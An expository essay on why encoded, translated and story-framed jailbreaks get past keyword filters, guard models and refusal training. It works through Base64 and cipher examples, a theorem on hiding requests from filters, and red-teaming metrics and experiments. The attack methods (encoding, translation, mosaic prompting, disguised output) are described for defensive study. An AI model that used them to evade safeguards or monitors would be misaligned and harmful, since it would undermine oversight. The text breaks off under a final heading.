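# Encoded, Multilingual and Narrative Jailbreaks: Why Keyword Filters and Manual Red-Teaming Fall Short, and What Adversarial Testing Requires

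## How language model safeguards and jailbreaks work

A large language model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that writes text, one short piece at a time, in response to a user's input. Developers want these models to answer almost all requests but decline a small class of them, such as requests for help with building a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's network. Safeguards are the measures that enforce this limit. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safeguards should have stopped.

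In many jailbreaks, the user encodes a request, translates it, or puts it in a story without changing its substance. Whether this works depends on which parts of the system process the request and exactly what text each part receives.

### One request, several checks

Dangerous requests make bad teaching examples, so suppose a chatbot's operator has forbidden bread recipes and a user types "How do I bake bread?"

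The request first reaches an input filter, which checks the prompt before the model receives it. The simplest is a keyword filter, which blocks text containing listed words or patterns. If "bread" is on the list, it blocks this request. Matching text this way takes very little compute, but the filter also blocks a question about the price of bread in Norway and lets through a question about baguettes.

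An operator who wants a better filter can put a guard model in the same place. A guard model is a separate classifier, usually smaller than the main model, that labels prompts or responses safe or unsafe. Its developers train it on many labelled examples, so it can respond to what a sentence is about as well as to the words in it. However, a second neural network then has to process every message, and it isn't always small. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around an open model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and their guard model had 8 billion. The relative increase in computation is smaller for large commercial models, but it is still significant. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first Constitutional Classifiers, which checked prompts and responses separately,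 added 23.7% to the computation required.

Sorting messages by topic first reduces the computation that safeguards need. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system in which a fast classifier checks whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Only messages on these topics go to a slower "safety reasoner", a model that compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk.

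A request that clears the input filter reaches the model, which refusal training has taught to decline harmful requests. The same network that could write a harmful answer writes the refusal, and it can draw on the whole conversation, including anything it can decode or translate. Refusing requires no second network because the model learned to do it during training. Refusal training is separate from external filters, as Anthropic's product line shows. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two have identical weights. Fable, for general use, has extra safeguards in high-risk fields, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users.

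Many current models reason through a problem in writing before they answer, and a monitor can read this chain of thought too. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) recommend monitoring it in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of leading models by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, because the reasoning may reveal that the model is complying with a harmful request even when its answer is encoded or in another language. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning whenever the model uses tools, "with significant compute cost", but that monitor looks for the model overstepping its user's instructions, not for a user trying to trick the model. OpenAI also reports that Astra controls the contents of its chain of thought better than its predecessor did, so a chain of thought that looks harmless is weaker evidence of safe behavior than it was.

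Safeguards can read a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, as well as the text itself. Reading them takes little extra computation because the model has already produced them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word) on one mid-sized open model, compared with around 8 billion for a small separate guard model. In the paper's system for Claude, a probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a guard model for a closer look. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for higher-risk uses. If the activations look suspicious, the system stops displaying the answer while a second check runs, then either resumes or ends it.

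The output filter is the last safeguard, and it checks the response before the user sees it. Its great advantage is that it can recognize what a response contains, such as a bread recipe, however the user phrased the question. This advantage shrinks if the response itself uses disguised language. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) got Claude to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", and a filter that read only the response had little information with which to identify the chemicals.

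Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced their separate filters with an "exchange classifier", which reads each response together with its prompt. This about halved the number of serious failures per attempt, but the safeguards cost 50% more to run. They brought the cost back down by using probes to find suspicious exchanges and sending only those to the large classifier. Anthropic estimates that the final version adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model.

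### Three ways to change the form

An encoded prompt is a request converted into different characters that the model can decode. In Base64, a standard scheme for packing data into plain letters and digits, "How do I bake bread?" becomes "SG93IGRvIEkgYmFrZSBicmVhZD8=". A simple letter-substitution cipher turns it into "Ubj qb V onxr oernq?" Anyone who reverses the encoding gets back the exact original sentence.

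Encoding can also make a request harder for the model to understand or answer correctly. Timm and colleagues applied at most one such transformation per attack, because combining them tends to produce prompts the model cannot parse. Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but got 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that scattered the request in fragments and disguised the output. The gap between the two attacks worried them more than the drop in accuracy reassured them, because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

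Translation replaces the words that a keyword filter looks for. "Sut ydw i'n pobi bara?" is Welsh for "How do I bake bread?", and anyone who reads Welsh can see its purpose, but a list of forbidden English words doesn't contain "bara". An operator can add it, but would then have to do the same for several thousand other languages. Researchers pay most attention to low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models and their safeguards.

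A narrative jailbreak places the request inside a story, role, poem or professional pretext that hides or excuses its purpose. An example is "Write a scene in which a retired baker talks her grandson through his first loaf." The prompt is in plain English and standard letters, but it appears to ask for fiction rather than a recipe. Decoding a Base64 prompt recovers the hidden sentence, and translating a Welsh one does much the same. A narrative prompt is harder to filter because there is nothing to decode or translate, and a novelist with no interest in baking might send exactly the same words.

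Attackers also mix techniques. Drawing mostly on public sources, Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks, including story framings, encodings, translations and false claims of authority. They count more than 100 million valid combinations, too many to write on a blocklist.

### Red-teaming, and how to score it

In manual red-teaming, people try by hand to make a system fail. The work is ad hoc when no plan sets what they cover, how long they try, or how they score the results. Automated red-teaming uses software to look for failures, often another language model that writes the attacks. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the usual case for automation, which is that manual work is slow and expensive, and can be inconsistent and miss whole types of attack. The review also points to research in which human oversight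 remains indispensable.

Attacks can be static or adaptive, and the difference matters a great deal no matter who or what carries them out. A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the target's replies. An attack written by a language model is still static if the model isn't given the target's replies, and so is a follow-up message that the tester scripted beforehand.

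OpenAI runs both static and adaptive tests on Astra. The static test uses a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat GPT models. Astra refused 97.3% of those in the high-risk biology group, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. Some of that gap may reflect a real advance, but OpenAI says that the prompts were designed to jailbreak earlier models, so Sol's score was bound to be poor. Astra's own score is more informative than the gap, because half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. In the adaptive test, the attacker gets a limited number of attempts on each request, and Astra passes only if all of them fail.

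The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a person or model judges to have obtained the harmful content. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers cut this rate from 86% to 4.4%. A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Timm and colleagues set the threshold at 75% of the requests.

An attack success rate is hard to interpret unless the report states which system was attacked. OpenAI's two jailbreak tests leave out the filters that surround Astra in production. Academic studies have often done the same, and Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, suspect that this made jailbreaks look more effective than they are in practice. When they added input and output filters, nearly every technique they tried could be detected by at least one filter. However,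 an operator has to choose filters before an attack and accept the false alarms from all of them.

Evaluating a filter also requires measuring its false alarms. A filter's false positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful items it wrongly passes. In a hypothetical test, two filters each receive 100 harmful requests and 900 harmless ones. Filter A is a decent guard model, while Filter B blocks everything.

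| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | A: 90, B: 100 | A: 10, B: 0 |
| 900 harmless requests | A: 9, B: 900 | A: 891, B: 0 |

B has a false negative rate of zero, against 10% for A, so it would look perfect in a test that used only the top row. The bottom row shows that B's false positive rate is 100%, against 1% for A, so nobody could use the product.

Harmful requests are rare in real traffic, so even if A blocks only 1% of harmless requests, most of what it blocks can be harmless. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, then in a million requests A would catch 90 harmful ones and block about 10,000 harmless ones. This is why developers try to reduce the rate by even fractions of a percent. Anthropic's first classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries, which the company considered a drawback, and it reports 0.05% for the new system.

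Actual systems often move along this trade-off. SecureBio, an outside tester, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 66.2% and 99%. Astra therefore had fewer false negatives but more false positives. Anthropic made a similar choice with Fable 5.1, accepting that its classifiers would block some benign cybersecurity work in exchange for a wider safety margin.

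Neither error rate, measured in one setting, reliably predicts the rate in another. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) counts the safe prompts that a model fully or partly refuses, and finds that the same defence can behave very differently on different models. Combining safeguards makes the error rates even harder to predict. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each adjustable safeguard in their stack to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. The safeguards' separate results implied that the whole stack would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. Where the data were good enough to tell, it also let through more attacks than the separate results implied. These were small, older models, and commercial stacks clearly produce far fewer false alarms, but it still seems likely that separate scores won't add up to a reliable prediction for a whole stack, so someone needs to test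 the assembled system.

The judge also makes errors. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 600 responses. The judge counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so it makes a system look safer than it is.

MLCommons (2026), an organisation that publishes AI benchmarks, says that ad hoc jailbreak testing produces results that are hard to defend, and wants testers to start from a taxonomy of attacks. Even good tests have limits. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two of the models it ranked, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that this is "not a certificate of safety".

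Why does a request that a model would refuse in plain English get through when someone encodes it, translates it or turns it into a story, even with filters on the model's input and output? And what must a test do before failed attacks count as evidence that a system is safe?

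## Theory: what a filter can miss when the model understands more

A filter can understand much less of a text than the model behind it does. A keyword filter is the extreme case because it understands nothing, so its failures are the easiest to follow.

### Blocking one word

Suppose an operator blocks the word "umbrella" to stop a chatbot from discussing umbrellas. If a user writes the word in Base64, as "dW1icmVsbGE=", the filter finds no match. The operator can block that string too, but the filter will still miss "IHVtYnJlbGxh", which is the same word encoded with a space before it. The two strings share no more than two consecutive characters.

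This happens because Base64 doesn't encode letter by letter. A computer stores each plain English letter or space as one byte, which is eight bits (ones and zeros). Base64, as Josefsson (2006) sets out in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, takes three bytes at a time, cuts their 24 bits into four groups of six, and looks up each group in an alphabet of 64 characters. Here is the start of "umbrella":

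| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Three letters | u, m, b |
| As bytes | 01110101 01101101 01100010 |
| Cut into sixes | 011101 010110 110101 100010 |
| As numbers | 29, 22, 53, 34 |
| In the Base64 alphabet | d, W, 1, i |

The word alone splits into "umb", "rel" and "la", with an equals sign to fill the gap at the end. Adding a space in front shifts the groups to " um", "bre" and "lla", which changes almost every character of the encoded text.

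Someone who knows this can write a better rule. The word can start at only three positions within a group, so it has only three Base64 forms. VirusTotal's *Text patterns*, part of the documentation for the pattern-matching tool YARA, describes an option that searches for all three. An operator would trim the characters that depend on neighboring letters and list "dW1icmVsbG", "VtYnJlbGxh" and "1bWJyZWxsY". Any unbroken Base64 text that contains the lower-case word contains one of these, so a keyword filter can catch the word in Base64 with three entries. However, it needs more entries to catch the word with a capital U, which changes the opening "dW1i" to "VW1i", or in a simple letter-substitution cipher, which turns the word into "hzoeryyn".

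A filter that blocks "umbrella" and its Base64 encodings will still miss "paraguas", the Spanish word for umbrella. The operator can add that word too, but a user can then write "the folding thing I hold over my head when it rains", which contains no forbidden word in any language and which the model will interpret correctly. The filter also blocks harmless requests, such as a charity worker asking for advice on joining an umbrella organisation. Adding words to the list catches more requests about umbrellas, but it also blocks more of these harmless ones.

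A guard model would probably do much better on the Spanish and the description, because it classifies text by meaning. It would recognize the Base64 only if it could read Base64, which a small model may not be able to do.

### Why the model itself complies

A prompt that gets past the filter still has to get past the model's own refusal training. It is a little puzzling that encoded prompts can do this, since a model that reads Base64 well enough to answer a question would seem able to read it well enough to refuse.

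In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations that researchers still use. They worked with GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which are now long out of date.

One explanation is called mismatched generalization. A model learns most of what it can do in pretraining, from a huge and varied body of text that includes some Base64. Refusal training comes later and uses far fewer examples, probably few or none of them in Base64. The model therefore learns to follow encoded instructions without learning to refuse the harmful ones. A comparison of two OpenAI models fits this account. GPT-3.5 Turbo was less vulnerable to Base64 requests because it mostly couldn't understand them, while the more capable GPT-4 could, and it answered some that it refused in plain English.

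The other explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a user can write a prompt that sets these aims against each other. Wei and colleagues tested this by asking for harmless-looking changes to how the reply was written. One attack told the model to open with an enthusiastic agreement, since a refusal rarely follows such an opening in ordinary text. It worked on 22% of 32 harmful requests to GPT-4, but on only 6% when they changed the required opening to "Hello!". Another attack banned the usual wording of a refusal. It worked on 25% of the requests, and on none when they reversed the rules. The numbers are small (6% is two requests), but the controls are good, and they suggest that the content of the instructions mattered, not merely their oddness.

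Narrative jailbreaks fit the second explanation well. A request for a scene about a baker is a request for help with fiction, which the model has been trained to give. They also fit the first, if refusal training included few harmful requests written as such scenes. An outsider would probably struggle to separate the two causes. Wei and colleagues, who had no access to the models' weights or training data, acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the pair as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies mismatched generalization to a newer model, combining attacks that the model can resist individually.

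Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not fix the problem. They attributed the competition between objectives to the training formula, which rewards good behavior but also penalizes the model for moving too far from what it was before safety training. The mismatch could even grow with scale, because refusal training has to cover each new ability. Training against known attacks had helped only narrowly. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, and even a harmless request inside the same role-play, but for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded.

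Refusal training has improved since then. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a static jailbreak test that included prompts from an attacker model kept out of Astra's training. The test suggests that refusals can extend to some attacks that developers didn't train on, which weakens the more pessimistic reading of the 2023 results. But refusals may still not extend as far as the model's understanding does.

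Wei and colleagues also called for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A guard model that can't decode Base64 can't flag a Base64 request, however well its developers trained it on English.

### A theorem about prompt filters

The argument for parity rested on examples, which an operator can hope to patch. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that doesn't depend on any particular encoding. Informally, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a way to write prompts that get harmful answers from it and that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones.

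The theorem allows the filter's developers to study the model by sending it prompts, but the filter can't use the model's weights when it screens messages. The theorem also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model, which is realistic because few operators want to pay for a filter as expensive to run as the model itself. The innocent prompts must be varied (technically, their source must have high entropy) so that the attacker can hide a message among them. The filter must also let nearly all of these innocent prompts through, since otherwise it could stop every attack by blocking everything.

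The remaining assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a calculation that is quick to set but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. In Rivest, Shamir and Wagner's 1996 version, the setter multiplies two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, then picks a starting number *r* and publishes *n* and *r*. The solver has to square *r*, keep the remainder after dividing by *n*, and do the same to each result, for *t* squarings in all. The solution is *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*.

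With *p* = 7 and *q* = 11, *n* is 77. Starting from 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The setter, who knows the primes, can skip most of this work. They calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, find that 2^10 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and need only 2^4 = 16. With numbers this small, the results repeat quickly and anyone could factor 77. With very large primes, the setter's shortcut still takes little time, while everyone else apparently has to do the squarings one after another. Nobody has proved that there is no other shortcut, but Ball and colleagues point to decades of cryptographic experience. A quantum algorithm would break this version, though cryptographers have proposed others that might survive.

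The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a forbidden request inside an ordinary-looking prompt:

1. A program that writes prompts chooses its words partly at random, using a string of random bits. Ball and colleagues designed a way of choosing words that lets anyone with the program work backward from the finished prompt to the bits. Normally some of this information would be lost. If three of the four possible pairs of bits lead to the same word, the word alone doesn't reveal which pair came up. Their method carries the leftover randomness into the choice of later words, where it can be recovered.
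2. The attacker sets a time-lock puzzle and encrypts the forbidden request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. After some further scrambling, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits to anyone without the time to solve the puzzle.
3. The attacker gives these bits to the prompt-writing program in place of random ones. The program produces an ordinary prompt, perhaps a question about watering tomatoes.
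4. The model recovers the bits from the tomato question, solves the puzzle, decrypts the forbidden request and answers it. If it finds nothing to decrypt, it answers the question about tomatoes.
5. The filter can recover the bits too, but it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell them from random bits. A fast filter that could pick out the attacker's prompts would also be a fast way to tell locked puzzles from random bits, which contradicts the assumption.

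The filter therefore can't block the attacker's tomato question without blocking innocent gardeners' questions about as often. Testing the model on ordinary prompts wouldn't expose the problem either, because on nearly all of them it behaves exactly like a model without the hidden mode.

Ball and colleagues also prove results for slower, more powerful filters. These results assume that the model shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key the attacker can use, so a filter without the model's secret can't decrypt the message in any practical amount of time. But this requires the model to help the attacker, which is a much stronger assumption.

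The paper has a separate theorem for output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The model hides a harmful message in the random choices behind its answer, locked in a puzzle that neither the model nor the filter has enough time to solve. A "harmfulness oracle" then opens the puzzle and scores the answer as harmful. The oracle stands for the outside world, where the consequences of an answer eventually become clear. The paper's hypothetical example is an AI-written business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients.

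This second theorem is much more worrying for advice whose effects nobody can judge in advance than for jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. A user who wants a forbidden recipe usually wants one that a person can read. In the proof, the time needed to open the puzzle grows exponentially with the model's running time, so an ordinary user would have trouble reading the hidden message too.

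### How far the theorem reaches

The prompt-filter theorem shows that at least one possible model defeats every fast filter, but it doesn't follow that any model on the market does. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a "contrived" way, and it certainly would, because a normal chatbot doesn't search a gardening question for random bits, carry out a long series of squarings and obey whatever it decrypts. A chatbot could do so only if someone built in this behavior or training produced it.

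Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains the work well but overstates the results by concluding that they should hold for "any filter-based alignment system".

The best reason to care about a contrived model is in the conference version of the paper, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. An outside body that imposes filters on models it can't inspect needs a filter that works for all of them, and a single counterexample shows that no fast filter does. This seems right to me for regulators, but I would give it less weight for a developer, who needs a filter for only one model and knows how that model was trained.

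Ball and colleagues also argue that security researchers have often dismissed theoretical weaknesses as artificial, only for thieves to exploit them later. Their example is a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, in which someone used a seemingly contrived flaw to steal over $60 million. That's a fair reason to take the theorem seriously, although we can't tell from one famous case how often attackers exploit such flaws.

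The theorem also doesn't put a number on "much faster". Formally, it covers filters that take far fewer than *t*^ε steps, where *t* sets the length of the puzzle and ε is some number between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and *t* were a million, the limit would be a thousand steps. This describes how the gap behaves as puzzles get longer, so an operator can't use it to determine whether a guard model with a tenth of the main model's computing power is too weak.

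Experiments are needed to show how often real filters fail. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tested whether more filtering could reduce the rate of harmful answers to zero. They start from the premise that refusal training makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible. They put filters around a range of models and increased the number of queries each filter could make. The rate of harmful answers fell, then levelled off above zero. But they used keywords to decide which answers were harmful, so some of the remaining answers may have been harmless ones that contained a flagged word. Staying above zero is also a weak result, since a rate of one harmful answer in a billion would count.

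Quanta Magazine reports more direct evidence that the gap between filter and model matters in practice. Researchers inspired by the theorem later disguised requests in a way that several commercial chatbots could undo but their filters could not.

### Replies, and what they cost

The easiest defense against Base64 is to decode the text before filtering it. Base64 has no key and, as Josefsson warns, "does not provide any computational confidentiality". The theorem requires a disguise that takes longer to remove than the filter has time for, and ordinary encodings take far less. Most of the operator's work is maintenance, because someone has to decide which encodings to try, and no list includes a cipher that a user has just invented.

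Decoding also causes mistakes. The word "umbrella" is valid Base64 because it has eight letters, all in the Base64 alphabet. It decodes to six bytes of gibberish, so a filter has to distinguish encoded messages from text that happens to be valid Base64. The standard also requires decoders to reject text with stray characters, but a language model may ignore those characters and read the message. A filter that treats text it can't decode as harmless would let such messages through.

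An operator could therefore reject anything the filter can't read. The filter would then no longer accept nearly all innocent prompts, as the theorem requires. It would block legitimate prompts from programmers debugging encoded data and from speakers of languages it handles badly. It still wouldn't stop the tomato question, which it can read. Only a much stricter rule would do that. If a chatbot accepts just 100 fixed questions, an attacker has fewer than seven bits in which to hide a message, far too few for a puzzle. The theorem's assumption of varied prompts would no longer hold, but hardly anyone would want to use the chatbot.

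A gentler option is to paraphrase the prompt. This changes the word choices that carry the hidden bits, so it might destroy the message without blocking the user. Ball and colleagues prove a limit on this defense too, but only for edits mild enough to leave a certain kind of hidden watermark intact, and no known watermark survives every edit. Heavy paraphrasing could still change what an honest user meant. It would also leave a narrative jailbreak largely intact, because the paraphrase would keep the story about the baker.

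Checking outputs avoids the prompt theorem because the filter no longer has to decode a disguised question. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers checked the answer as the model wrote it, and used an input filter to catch attempts to get around that check. This requires running a second classifier on every answer, and may add a delay. Users can also evade output checks without cryptography, by combining several permissible answers into an impermissible one, which *LLM Censorship* (2023) calls "mosaic prompting". If bread recipes were banned, for example, someone could ask about flour, yeast and oven temperatures on different days and assemble a recipe from the answers. To catch this, a filter would need to evaluate a user's requests together, and even then the user could split them between two accounts.

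A filter as capable as the model would remove the gap in computing power on which the main theorem depends. This is what Wei and colleagues meant by parity. Such a filter could roughly double the computation for each exchange if it checked everything. Ball and colleagues note that Llama Guard 4, a recent guard model, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models. They also ask who would align a filter that powerful, and why anyone who had a trustworthy one wouldn't use it in place of the model.

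That objection is weaker than it looks, because a filter only has to label text and need not be trained to please the user. It should therefore suffer less from competing objectives than a chatbot, even one of the same size. Operators can save money by sending only suspicious messages to the large filter, but if a cheaper filter decides which messages are suspicious, the gap in understanding returns at that stage.

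Reading the model's internal signals deals with this better. The theorem assumes an external filter with no access to the model's weights or internal workings. In the proof, the model has to decrypt the forbidden request before answering it, so the request appears unencrypted at some point in the model's computation. A probe on the activations could in principle detect it there without solving the puzzle again. For the same reason, the conference paper's conclusion that resources for safety must match or exceed those for capability is too strong. It may hold for external filters, but a probe reuses work the model has already done. Cunningham and colleagues' probe-based system takes little compute to run and held up well against human attackers.

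Operators who rent a model through another company's service usually can't see its activations, so probes are mainly an option for developers and people who run open models. Probes also learn from examples, so they may miss a disguise that produces activations unlike any in their training data, for much the same reason that GPT-4 answered questions in Base64.

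## Experiments with encoded prompts

After Wei and colleagues' 2023 Base64 results with GPT-4, researchers found that other encodings worked too. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Yuan and colleagues chatted with leading models in cipher and some ciphers worked almost every time on several kinds of harmful request. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) cites success rates of up to 88% against GPT models for 2024 attacks that used newly invented encodings.

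Some later models can read an encoded request and still refuse it. *Experimental Evaluation of Non-Natural Language Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs* (Nguyen, Kumar and colleagues, January 2026) reports tests of 14 models from April to June 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash decoded harmful Base64 requests and declined them. GPT-4.1 and ChatGPT-4o still gave harmful answers to some, and most of the prompts bypassed Grok 3's safeguards. These models are now out of date, but testers of frontier systems in 2026 still include encodings among their attacks.

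### What ten prompts can show

Nguyen and colleagues disguised each of ten harmful instructions in four ways. On average, encoding the instruction in Base64 succeeded 46% of the time, drawing its key words in ASCII art 45%, splitting it into pieces 52%, and adding a string of machine-optimized gibberish 38%.

These rates are hard to interpret because they include all unclear or irrelevant replies as well as harmful ones. Two Llama models and a Mistral model couldn't decode Base64 and wrote about something else, which counted as a successful attack.

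The sample is also tiny. With ten prompts per technique, one reply moves a model's score by ten percentage points, so the results can't rank models with similar scores. But they can show that a weakness exists. GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to all ten prompts with drawn words, and even one would have disproved a claim that it always refuses them. Ten refusals are much weaker evidence that a model lacks the weakness, because a model that complies with one such request in ten would still refuse all ten about 35% of the time.

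### Comprehension and refusal

Most studies count only harmful answers as successful attacks, which can overstate a model's safety. A model that can't read a prompt can't answer it, so it gets a perfect safety score.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, had a 0% success rate against five open models, including the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, even without the paper's own defense. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also tried ROT13 on several models, including a Qwen2.5 model of the same size, but leaves out the results because none of the models could decode it. The 0% for Qwen2.5 in the first paper is therefore probably due to the model's inability to decode the prompts rather than to safety.

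One remedy is to send harmless requests in the same encoding as well. Zhang, Xu and colleagues did this with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. Their main encoding replaced letters with characters that look nearly the same, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". All four models could usually read it. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused.

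| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

The last column shows that Llama no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, while Qwen still did so fairly well. An ordinary jailbreak test would miss this because it would report only the third column of numbers, where Llama looks slightly safer than the rest.

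Llama could read the characters but refused everything, mainly in reaction to the template around each request. Like most tests of this kind, this one put each encoded request inside a template that announced the encoding and asked the model to work with it. When Zhang and colleagues put ordinary, unencoded text in the same template, Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests. Qwen refused only 12%, about as many as with no template.

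Leaving out harmless requests can also hide the effects of training. Tülu 3's developers released versions of the model from successive stages of its training. Between the first and last versions, refusals of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Refusals of encoded harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%, a substantial improvement that a test with only harmful prompts would have missed.

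These are small models, and a second encoding gave different results, with Llama refusing 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones. The experiments therefore don't show that encodings generally make models refuse everything. Testers still need harmless prompts to tell whether a model is refusing harmful requests specifically or encoded prompts in general.

Even with both kinds of prompt, the judge needs a way to record that a model didn't understand the prompt. None of the four models could read Base64, and models often just repeat an encoded prompt back. Zhang and colleagues' judge counted such an echo as a refusal. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), which tests models that take images as well as text, describes the reverse error, in which a judge mistakes an echoed harmful request for a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues sensibly labeled unrelated and unclear replies separately in their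 raw data, but they lost this distinction when they added those replies to the harmful ones.

### Reading a request and answering it

Maskey and colleagues studied refusal by asking five models from 2024 to decode text and do nothing else. Some of the texts were harmless, some were harmful instructions, and some were the opening lines of harmful answers. A model should be about equally good at decoding all three with a given cipher, so if it recovers harmless text more often than harmful text, the difference is a rough measure of how often it refuses.

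With a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a few places, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 99% of the harmless texts exactly, but only 64% of the harmful instructions and 78% of the harmful answers. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o were 90%, 76% and 95%. Claude therefore held back more on the instructions than on the answers, and GPT-4o didn't hold back on the answers. This seems the wrong way round, because a decoded answer is more likely to be useful than a decoded instruction. However, the answers were only short openings with little worth withholding, so the test probably understates how much the models would hold back on complete answers.

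The harmless texts also show which ciphers each model can read. On Atbash, which reverses the alphabet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.96 out of 1 across three accuracy measures, GPT-4o averaged 0.39, and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 0.08. In a jailbreak test that used Atbash, Gemini might well have looked like the safest of the three because it was the worst at reading the cipher.

A more capable model may therefore be vulnerable to more encodings, so an encoding that failed against last year's model is worth retrying on this year's. Capability alone doesn't make a model less safe, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet could read Base64 and still refused.

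### The quality of jailbroken answers

An attacker needs an answer that is correct as well as compliant. Researchers call the loss of accuracy under a jailbreak the "jailbreak tax". Cunningham and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4 suggested that this loss could be large.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured the jailbreak tax on five Claude models. They used 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them involving ciphers, and five sets of harmless multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, assuming a determined attacker would do the same.

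Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7%. These losses are relative, so a model that normally got 60% right would get 40% after losing a third of its accuracy. Much of the difference came from decoding, since Opus 4.5 could read four ciphers that Haiku couldn't, and a model that misreads a question will usually get it wrong.

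The loss was greater on questions that required reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond and 12% on a test that mostly requires recalling facts. In a preliminary experiment on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40%. The loss may therefore be much greater for someone who wants help with a long project than for someone who wants a fact.

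These averages include many jailbreaks that no longer work. Zhu and colleagues also tested the jailbreaks on 25 harmful biology prompts against the classifier that Anthropic uses to protect its models, and most almost never got through. A few complicated ciphers evaded it 52% to 92% of the time, but reduced the model's accuracy by roughly a third. Only a machine-optimized string placed before the question, which stays in plain text, combined high evasion with almost no loss of accuracy.

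For encodings, there still seems to be a trade-off between getting past a good filter and getting a good answer. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to rely on this trade-off when arguing that a model is safe. That's sensible, given how quickly the loss in answer quality shrank from one Claude model to the next. However, they tested only one family of models and had to assume that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones.

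### Guard models on encoded text

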